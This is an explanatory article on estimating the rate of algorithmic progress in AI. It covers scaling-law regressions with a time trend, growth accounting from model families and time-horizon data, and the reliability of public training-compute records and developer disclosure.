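# How reliable are estimates of algorithmic progress in AI? Data quality and model assumptions

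## What is being estimated, and three ways to estimate it

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network architectures, better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network during training) and better training data. Because it includes better data, some authors prefer the name "software progress". Researchers usually state the rate as a factor per year. At 3× a year, a result that took 9 units of computation two years ago takes 1 unit today. The rate covers only training, not efficiency gains in running finished models.

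Researchers infer the rate of algorithmic progress, mostly from records of past models, because nobody observes it directly. For each model, they need to know how much computation its training took, how well it performs and when it came out.

### The quantities involved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. For language models it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The factor is 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

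The oldest measure of a language model's performance is the loss, its average error in predicting the next token of a text. Researchers compute it as cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the same model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models, measured on the company's own code. These losses correspond to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to under 2.3. The loss can never reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest loss any model could reach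 is called the loss floor, and OpenAI does not know where it lies for its data.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the dataset. Most work on language models starts from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss floor. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, at rates set by the scaling exponents α and β. If α is 0.3, for instance, doubling the number of parameters cuts the middle term by about 19%.

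Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early example, which they labelled speculative. Between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

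For a single invention, the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute must increase to match the newer method's performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates a gain of 7.2× for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.

The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance to halve, and it equals the doubling time of effective compute. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/h, so eight months gives 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8× a year.

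| Halving time | Factor per year | Total gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | about 13× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | about 100× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 180× |
| 6 months | 4× | about 1,000× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | about 100,000× |
| 2.1 months | 50× | about 310 million× |

The choice of unit affects how uncertain a result looks, because a narrow interval in months can cover a wide range of yearly factors. Shortening the halving time from 16 months to 12 raises the yearly factor only from about 1.7× to 2×, while shortening it from 4 months to 2 raises it from 8× to 64×.

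Forecasts compound the rate of algorithmic progress over years, so errors in it grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2× to 6×. Together, these make effective compute grow 10-fold to 30-fold a year, and after four years the fast case is 81 times the slow one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could cause AI progress to accelerate and sustain itself, and found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all other inputs combined. The rate also matters for legal limits on training compute, because a regulator must lower the limit when a dangerous model can be trained with less compute, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points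 out.

### Three designs

The most direct method is to compare the training compute of models that reach the same score at different dates. For example, three hypothetical models might all score 60% on the same test.

| Model | Release | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 16 × 10²³ FLOP |
| B | January 2024 | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| C | January 2025 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |

Compute falls 16-fold from A to C, which is four halvings in 24 months, so the halving time is 6 months and the rate is 4× a year. A straight line fitted to all three points on a logarithmic scale gives the same rate, because B is exactly midway in time and does not affect the slope. But A and B alone give 2× a year, and B and C alone give 8×. If an outside estimate of C's compute was too low by a factor of two, and its developer really used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, then the fall from A to C is 8-fold, the halving time is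 8 months and the rate is 2.8× a year.

Real comparisons of this kind often have about as few data points per score. In *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) sorted recent models into bands of similar capability and measured the slope in each band. The median was 16× a year. Models released close together can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around 5× less training compute. Taken literally, that is a rate of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

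A regression uses all the models at once, whether or not their scores match. The researcher fits an equation in which performance depends on compute and the date, then calculates how much extra compute would have given the same improvement as one more year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on one scale, so that each model has a single capability score. In its fitted equation, the score rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and by 0.297 for each year at constant compute. One year is therefore worth 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, units of log compute. Since e raised to 1.77 is about 6, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year. Regression allows a larger sample, but the estimate depends on the equation being right.

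Both designs use the existing historical record. In controlled retraining, researchers instead train the old and new methods themselves under the same conditions and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same result. This removes differences in data, tuning and test procedure. The main obstacle is cost, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a recent example for language models, relied on training runs far smaller than commercial ones.

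### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, combined retraining with a fixed score. The score was the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 result on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, set off the wave of interest in deep learning. They trained open-source versions of later architectures until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. They calculated compute by multiplying operations per image, images per pass through the dataset, and the number of passes. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes and used half the compute on each. They estimated that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months.

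The 44× estimate is sensitive to how the models were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported 30×. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by 2× to 4×. Hernandez and Brown still considered their result an underestimate because it leaves out whatever efficiency gain made AlexNet's performance possible. Rates also differed by task. For machine translation, they calculated a 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years, a halving time of 6 months.

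In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) regressed accuracy in published ImageNet results on compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months, or efficiency gains of about 10× to 1.4× a year.

Part of their explanation for getting 9 months rather than 16 is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar, which early models could also clear with a moderate increase in compute. Old methods do much worse against a higher bar, so measured progress is faster. In their own calculation, the halving time was 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy (where only the first guess counts) of 60% and 0.67 months for 88%. They also suspected that a retrained old model benefits from modern software libraries, which would shrink the measured gain.

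Very different parameter values fitted Erdil and Besiroglu's data almost equally well. They also had too few models to test whether the rate of progress varied from year to year, so they assumed it was constant and warned readers not to conclude that progress really had been steady. Ho and colleagues applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

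### The present spread

In yearly terms that interval runs from 1.8× to 6.3×, which matches the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The wider literature is far less settled. Anson Ho, one of the two lead researchers on the language-model study, collected the estimates in February 2026 in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI. Besides the work described above it covers a 2025 regression by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. These are the entries that mainly concern pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text:

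| Estimate | Central value per year | Range | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | regression |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× | regression |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | regression |
| The same, ordinary least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× | regression |
| The same, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× | same score |
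| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× | same score |

Ho describes the error bars in the accompanying chart as running from about 1.1× to 300× a year, which does not quite match the table, but the range is very wide in both. At 1.1× the compute requirement takes more than seven years to halve, and at 300× it takes about six weeks. A published interval can also change a lot when the data are updated. In the first row, a recalculation on updated data raised the upper end from about 6× to 64× without changing the central value.

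*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the algorithmic improvements all developers share from those each keeps to itself. It estimates that shared improvements produced only a 7.5-fold gain in total, over a period in which frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. The compute needed for a given capability differed between developers by up to 61-fold. If that is right, a single yearly rate for the whole field averages over companies with very different levels of efficiency.

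Ho nonetheless thinks "several times per year" is a fair reading, partly because different approaches all allow for fast progress. That agreement should count for somewhat less because every estimate in the table uses observational records of existing models, which have many of the same gaps. But a separate comparison in the survey also suggests fast progress. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute, which implies progress of roughly 2× to 5× a year.

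Ho's best guess is higher, at 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. It covers all training compute, including post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. There is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, so this part of the guess rests mostly on judgement. Ho admits that the number might change from one day to the next.

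## The standard regression, a scaling law with a time trend

In 2024, Ho and colleagues published the regression that later estimates for language models most often build on or dispute. It starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. The law describes a single set of training methods, so it predicts the same loss for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens whether it was trained in 2014 or in 2023. Ho and colleagues added the date, so that the predicted loss also falls over time.

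### Adding the date to the law

Better methods let a model perform as if it had more parameters, or as if its training text were longer. Ho and colleagues assumed that both advantages grow exponentially, and wrote them as effective parameters and effective data:

N_eff = N × e^(pY)

D_eff = D × e^(qY)

Y is the publication date in years since a reference year, and p and q are growth rates. If q is 0.9, a model trained on 10 billion tokens one year after the reference year performs like a model trained on about 25 billion tokens with the reference year's methods, because e^0.9 is about 2.5.

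Putting the effective sizes into the scaling law in place of the actual ones gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−τ_N·Y) + (B/D^β) × e^(−τ_D·Y)

where τ_N = α × p and τ_D = β × q. These two time coefficients are the proportional yearly fall in each term when the model and the dataset stay the same size. The regression estimates them together with the exponents α and β.

The equation makes the strong assumption that efficiency depends only on the date, which means that every developer has equally good methods at any given moment. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho now calls this clearly false, since some labs have better algorithms and data than others.

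Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 models with published results on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They used at most three models from any one paper. The constants A and B differ between the three tests because some texts are harder to predict than others, but the exponents and time coefficients are the same for all three. Ho and colleagues left out the loss floor E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Including it changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months. They chose this equation after comparing how well about 90 specifications predicted the loss of a model left out of the fit. Its predictions had an R² of about 0.91.

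### From coefficients to a halving time

Effective data double when e^(qY) = 2, which takes ln 2/q years. Since q = τ_D/β, the doubling time for data is

T_D = (β/τ_D) × ln 2

and by the same reasoning the doubling time for parameters is

T_N = (α/τ_N) × ln 2

Effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, so it grows at the rate p + q and its doubling time is

T_C = ln 2/(p + q)

which is also the halving time. The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gives these estimates:

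| | Scaling exponent (95% interval) | Time coefficient (95% interval) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 |
| Data | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 |
| Compute | | | 0.96 |

A growth rate of 0.96 a year is an annual factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6×. The halving time is 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years, about 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) differs because it is the median of 100 bootstrap fits, each on a random resample of the dataset.

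All four coefficients are small, and the rate of progress is calculated by dividing one of them by another. At an exponent of 0.040, doubling the dataset lowers the data term by 2.7%. A year of progress lowers it by 3.5%, which equals about 1.3 doublings of the dataset. If the exponent were 0.023, the bottom of its interval, the same 3.5% would equal 2.3 doublings, and the yearly gain in effective data would rise from 2.5× to 4.8×. At 0.062, the top of the interval, the gain would be 1.8×. Because loss responds so weakly to scale, a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large amount of compute.

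Neither time coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own, since both intervals include zero. Their sum does, because errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other. The dataset gives each model's total loss, but not how much of it comes from having too few parameters and how much from having too little text. A faster trend in one term can therefore be balanced by a slower trend in the other with little change in the predictions. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 1,000 resampled datasets, a high value of one coefficient went with a low or negative value of the other, and their sum was positive in 95.2% of cases.

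The split between gains from using parameters better and gains from using data better changed a lot in one of their own checks. They refitted the equation using every model from each paper, and allowed for similar errors among models from the same paper. This gave 0.026/0.076 + 0.016/0.031 = 0.34 + 0.52 = 0.86. The share of progress from using parameters better rose from 6% to 40%, but the total only fell from 2.6× a year to 2.4×. Ho has since written in the Epoch AI survey that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the split, while the overall rate was much steadier. The regression is therefore weak evidence that most progress came from using data more efficiently, although the table above seems to show this.

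### Why the published interval changed

The abstract of the version that Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later in 2024 gives a different headline estimate, a halving time of about 8 months with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The calculation behind it is also different, although the result looks like the earlier estimate with more uncertainty.

Between the first version and the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors, and changed how they pool results from different equations. The first version pooled the ten fits that best predicted left-out models, and one equation could appear several times with different settings of a penalty on large coefficients. The NeurIPS version counts each equation once, at its best setting, so the pool better reflects how much the equations disagree. The first version's headline estimate came from the preferred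 equation alone, while the NeurIPS abstract uses the pooled estimate.

| Fit | Median halving time | 95% interval | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| First version, pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| NeurIPS version, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 2.4 to 14.8 months | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
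| NeurIPS version, pooled | 7.5 months | 0.9 to 24.6 months | 3.0× (1.4× to about 10,000×) |

The pooled 90% interval is 1.7 to 22.5 months, which the abstract rounds to 2 and 22. The main text of the NeurIPS paper calls it a 95% interval in one place, but the appendix gives the 95% interval as 0.9 to 24.6 months. A range of 2 to 22 months is equivalent to 64× to 1.5× per year, which is the range Ho's survey lists for this study.

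The updated data explain only part of the jump in the upper end from about 6× to 64×. With the preferred equation in both versions, the corrections raised the upper end from 6.3× to 32× and the central estimate from 2.7× to 3.9×. The pooled interval was already very wide in the first version, with an upper end of 256×. Ho and colleagues see reason to doubt the extremely fast rates at that end, but published them for transparency. Whitfill later also found a bug in the study's code, but according to Epoch AI it made little difference to the numbers.

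The split between parameters and data is also unstable. The corrected coefficients give −0.001/0.083 + 0.038/0.030, or about 1.25 a year. The parameter term is now slightly negative, so all of the estimated progress comes from the data term.

Even the narrow interval gives a wide range of forecasts. Over five years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives 4.2 halvings, or an 18-fold gain. At 8.4 months the gain is about 140-fold, and at 4.5 months about 10,000-fold. The NeurIPS interval is wider still, with a gain of about 7-fold at 22 months and a billion-fold at 2 months. That range is too wide for planning unless there is some other reason to rule out most of it.

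### How much came from compute and how much from algorithms

Ho and colleagues also used their results to estimate how much algorithms and physical compute each contributed to better language models. Extending the estimated trend in algorithmic efficiency from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×. For physical compute, they used a doubling time of six months, which gives about a million-fold increase over the same period. Together, these figures imply that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, with physical compute accounting for a little under 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

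The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. Such a pair could hardly exist, because an early researcher would have had to train an old kind of model with an enormous amount of compute. Ho and colleagues say their work is not compelling evidence that today's methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

They made a second calculation with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It takes the factors that lowered the predicted perplexity between two models and averages what each one adds over every order in which they could have arrived. Compute scaling received 60–95% of the credit and algorithms 5–40%, depending on the pair:

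| From | To | Share for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 21% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 7% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 5% |

The second row covers the step from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to a transformer, the architecture that replaced recurrent networks. That step included one of the largest algorithmic changes in the field, yet 79% of the credit goes to having more parameters because the equation has no term for architecture. Its only inputs are the model's size, the dataset's size, the date and the test, so algorithms can get credit for no more than two years of the average trend. Ho and colleagues had to add a separate term to estimate the transformer's own contribution, and their estimate rose from 7.2× to 9.6× in the NeurIPS version.

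Both ways of attributing the improvement also depend on the scaling exponents. If the regression had estimated higher exponents, both would have attributed more of the improvement to compute and less to the time trend.

### Compute and the date rise together

The most serious weakness of this design is that newer models are also bigger. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a similar 4.1× a year for notable models. The regression has to separate the part of each year's fall in loss that comes from extra compute from the part that comes from better methods, and Ho and colleagues list this difficulty among their study's limitations.

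A simplified model shows what happens when it draws the line in the wrong place. Suppose that loss depends on total compute C and on the date:

ln L = c − β ln C − τY

Here β is the slope, which measures how strongly loss responds to compute, and τ is the time trend. The true rate of progress is τ/β in log units, or a factor of e^(τ/β) a year.

Now let compute grow at a steady log rate g, so that ln C rises by g each year. Then

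ln L = constant − (βg + τ)Y

and the losses depend only on the sum βg + τ. Any slope fits the data perfectly as long as the trend makes up the difference. If the estimated slope is β̂, the estimated trend has to be τ + (β − β̂)g, and dividing by the slope gives

estimated rate = (τ + (β − β̂)g)/β̂

If the estimated slope on compute is too low, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high for two reasons. The regression attributes to the date some of the improvement that came from compute, and it then converts each unit of improvement attributed to the date into too much compute.

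Suppose β = 0.05, τ = 0.05 and compute grows fourfold a year, so g is ln 4, or 1.39. This value of β is realistic, since Ho and colleagues' exponents imply that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −1/20. The true rate of progress is τ/β = 1 log unit a year, or 2.7×. If the regression gives a slope of 0.035 instead of 0.05, the missing 0.015, multiplied by 1.39, adds 0.021 to the time trend, raising it to 0.071. Dividing this by 0.035 gives 2.02 log units, so true progress of 2.7× a year appears as about 7.6×.

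| Estimated slope | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 30× |
| 0.035 | 7.6× |
| 0.050 (true value) | 2.7× |
| 0.065 | 1.6× |
| 0.080 | 1.1× |

The errors are lopsided. A slope estimate 30% too low nearly triples the yearly factor, while one 30% too high lowers it to 1.6×. At an estimated slope of about 0.086, there would appear to be no progress. Every row of the table fits the losses equally well, so a high R² on held-out models cannot be used to tell which slope is right.

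In real data, compute and date are not perfectly correlated. The models in Ho and colleagues' dataset span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and models from the same year differ greatly in size. A regression can estimate the slope only because of these differences, and the estimate is correct only if developers who use more compute do not also have systematically better or worse methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that their methods probably do differ systematically.

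The slope seems to be a real problem here. Ho and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.068 and 0.040, while Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated values of around 0.3. Ho and colleagues explain the difference by saying that about 80% of their models with known compute lie between roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. That may well be right, but it also means that their data are poorly suited to distinguishing a low exponent from a high one, and the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the exponent.

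Ho and colleagues also tried an equation much like the simplified model, with total compute in place of separate parameters and data. It produced a slope of only 0.004 and a halving time of one to five months. A halving time of one month would be about 4,000× a year. They reasonably rejected the equation because it treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. They also reported that it predicted left-out models very badly. That was true in the first version of the paper, where its error was about 15 times that of the preferred equation. In the NeurIPS version, after the data corrections, its error is only about a fifth larger (0.055 against 0.047), so predictive accuracy alone is no longer much of a reason to reject it, although the text still describes its performance as very poor.

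Comparing models that reach the same loss gives a halving time without an estimate of the slope, which describes how loss responds to compute. Ho and colleagues made a few such comparisons as a check. In the first version of the paper, models with about the same perplexity as Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher gave halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months respectively. In the NeurIPS version, two comparisons gave 11.7 and 16.6 months, while the preferred equation gave 6.1 months. A slope that was too low would produce a gap in this direction, but so could noise, because each comparison uses only a handful of models.

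### Taking the slope from model families

Another remedy is to estimate the slope from different data. Developers often release a model in several sizes, all trained with the same recipe. Within such a family, differences in performance come from compute and not from better methods, so a line fitted to the family's results gives the slope directly. A researcher can then use that slope to calculate how much of the total improvement over the years came from growth in compute, and treat the rest as algorithmic progress. Economists use a similar method, called growth accounting, to estimate productivity growth.

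This is where the main estimate of 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from. Its slope of 0.168 is an average over three generations of Meta's open Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes differ, and the result differs with them:

| Family | Slope | Yearly rise in score at fixed compute | Compute saving per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
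| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Higher scores are better here, so the signs differ from those for loss, but the arithmetic is the same. The slope is 40% lower for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2. With the lower slope, less of the historical improvement is attributed to compute, so the yearly remainder rises from 0.26 to 0.40. Dividing this larger remainder by the smaller slope raises the estimate from 4× to 20×. The paper does not explain the low Llama 3.1 slope. It treats the resulting estimate as more suspect than the others but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to drop it. The estimate varies fivefold depending on which of three model families from one company supplies the slope.

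Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied growth accounting to a different measure of performance. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tracked it for models released since 2019. If the time horizon depends on effective compute, then

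growth of time horizon = slope × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

with every growth rate in log units a year, and so

growth of efficiency = growth of time horizon/slope − growth of compute

In round numbers, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 1.19 log units a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the slope at about 0.454, so effective compute must have grown by 1.19/0.454, or 2.62 log units a year. Fourfold annual growth in actual compute accounts for 1.39 of the 2.62, which leaves 1.23 for efficiency, or about 3.4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues' calculation uses compute estimates for the non-Chinese models in METR's data and gives 1.265 log units, or 3.5× a year. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614 log units, or 1.9× to 37×.

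The central estimate is close to that of Ho and colleagues. Its advantages are that it includes some of the gains from post-training and uses time horizon, which is closer to what people want from AI than loss on Wikipedia articles. The estimate also doesn't rely on the most contestable assumption in the paper's forecasts, that compute for experiments is the only input that matters for research.

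The evidence for the slope is limited, however. It comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba). Whitfill and colleagues measured the time horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. Llama 3.1 is also the family whose slope looked suspiciously low in the benchmark study. With the round numbers above, a slope of 0.35 would give 7.4× a year and 0.55 would give 2.2×. The published interval allows for statistical error in the slope, but data from two families give little information about how much slopes vary across others, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying the result more widely.

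The slope within a model family may also differ from the slope across successive generations of models. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so only the number of parameters grew. Successive generations have usually grown in both parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could reach the same predicted loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. After the adjustment, a single slope fitted both families better, with R² rising from 0.906 to 0.949. Some flattening remained at the largest sizes, which may mean that the slope falls as compute grows.

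Taking the slope from model families removes the need to separate the effect of compute from the effect of the date within one historical dataset. The estimate of algorithmic progress is still whatever compute at the assumed slope does not explain, so it includes any error in the records. If compute had actually grown fivefold a year instead of fourfold, with the other round numbers unchanged, the estimate would be 2.7× a year instead of 3.4×.

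## Records of training compute, model size and data

Most of the training compute figures behind these rates are estimates made by people outside the company that trained the model. Epoch AI runs the largest public database of them. Its staff copy the developer's own figure when there is one, and otherwise calculate compute from the model's design or the training hardware. If the developer discloses neither, they sometimes infer compute from test scores.

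### Three ways to reconstruct a compute figure

According to *Estimation*, the methods guide for Epoch AI's database, staff prefer to estimate training compute by counting operations when they know enough about the model. For a language model, they usually calculate this as 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs, where an epoch is one complete pass through the training text. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they count only the active parameters.

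The rule is less accurate for small models. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting layer by layer, Epoch AI gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The rule is nearly 40% too high because about 62 million of the parameters are in tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up a value in a table takes almost no arithmetic. These tables hold only a small share of a large model's parameters.

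The hardware method uses a different formula:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if utilization was 30%, or 13.5 × 10²¹ FLOP if it was 50%.

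When a developer publishes enough detail, estimates of training compute based on hardware agree well with those based on parameters and tokens. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10²³ from parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%.

Inferring compute from benchmark scores is much riskier. Staff use models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each of many benchmarks, then read off the compute that corresponds to the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Using this estimate to measure algorithmic progress is circular. Suppose a score of 70% corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP on the curve, and a new model reaches 70% with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because its developer has better methods. The database would list the model at 10²⁵ FLOP and omit the efficiency gain.

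For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI staff fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This probably improves the compute estimates, but it assumes the efficiency that a study of algorithmic progress is meant to measure. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these records from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and labels each record with its estimation method so that users can filter them out. Without that filter, the compute column includes the circular estimates.

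### Confidence grades and disclosure

Epoch AI grades each record by the most uncertain of its entries for compute, parameters and dataset size. It treats the grades as 90% confidence intervals:

| Grade | Accurate to within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | the developer's own figure, or a calculation that only assumes a normal utilization |
| Likely | 10× either way | a calculation with an important detail missing |
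| Speculative | 31× either way | plausible ranges for undisclosed hardware and training time |

One missing detail can lower the grade, as with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is graded Speculative because its estimate comes from second-hand reports about hardware and training time. A Speculative interval spans a factor of almost 1,000, equivalent to about seven years of algorithmic progress at the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues originally estimated.

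Epoch AI has training compute, reported or estimated, for only 38% of the 3,731 models in the database. It has parameter counts for 64%, the number of epochs for 22%, and its preferred measure of utilization for only 2%.

Developers disclose the least about the largest new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's data, found that developers had not directly reported training compute for recent American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Almost no leading American models therefore seem to have a disclosed compute figure, and their points on compute charts are outsiders' estimates.

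*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that training compute was among the topics they were most opaque about. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Six of the 13, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, earned no points for basic information such as model size and architecture, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). More recent data will not necessarily make estimates of algorithmic progress more precise, because the newest models have the poorest records.

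### What counts as training data

Ho and colleagues faced less secrecy because their dataset ends in 2023 and comes mostly from research papers. Their equation uses parameters and data separately, so they did not need to infer compute from scores. They still had to fill gaps. If a paper did not state its model's size but followed a well-known design, they used the size of the earlier model with that design. For other models, they relied on later papers that mentioned the size, or calculated it from the number and width of the layers.

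When a paper left out the number of epochs, they estimated it where they could:

epochs = (tokens per sequence × sequences per batch × training steps) / tokens in the dataset

For example, a model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, each 512 tokens long, processes about 3.3 billion tokens. If its dataset has 100 million tokens, that is about 33 epochs. Many papers did not report enough for even this calculation, and the number of epochs remained unknown for about 90 models.

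The number of epochs matters because "training data" can mean the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The original estimate uses dataset size, so the quantity that halves every 8.4 months is not strictly training compute. For example, the estimate treats training a model once on 100 million tokens the same as training it on them 33 times, although the second takes 33 times as much compute.

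Ho and colleagues tested how much this matters by refitting their preferred equation with the number of tokens processed ("tokens seen"). They also tried a version in which repeated text counts for less, because Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had found that the benefit of repeating text drops significantly after about four epochs. For both, they either dropped the roughly 90 models whose number of epochs was unknown or assumed one epoch for each.

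| Definition of training data | Models with unknown epochs | Halving time (95% interval) | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | not applicable | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Tokens seen | dropped | 3.5 months (1.4 to 20.9) | 11× (1.5× to 380×) |
| Tokens seen | assumed one epoch | 9.1 months (4.8 to 16.9) | 2.5× (1.6× to 5.7×) |
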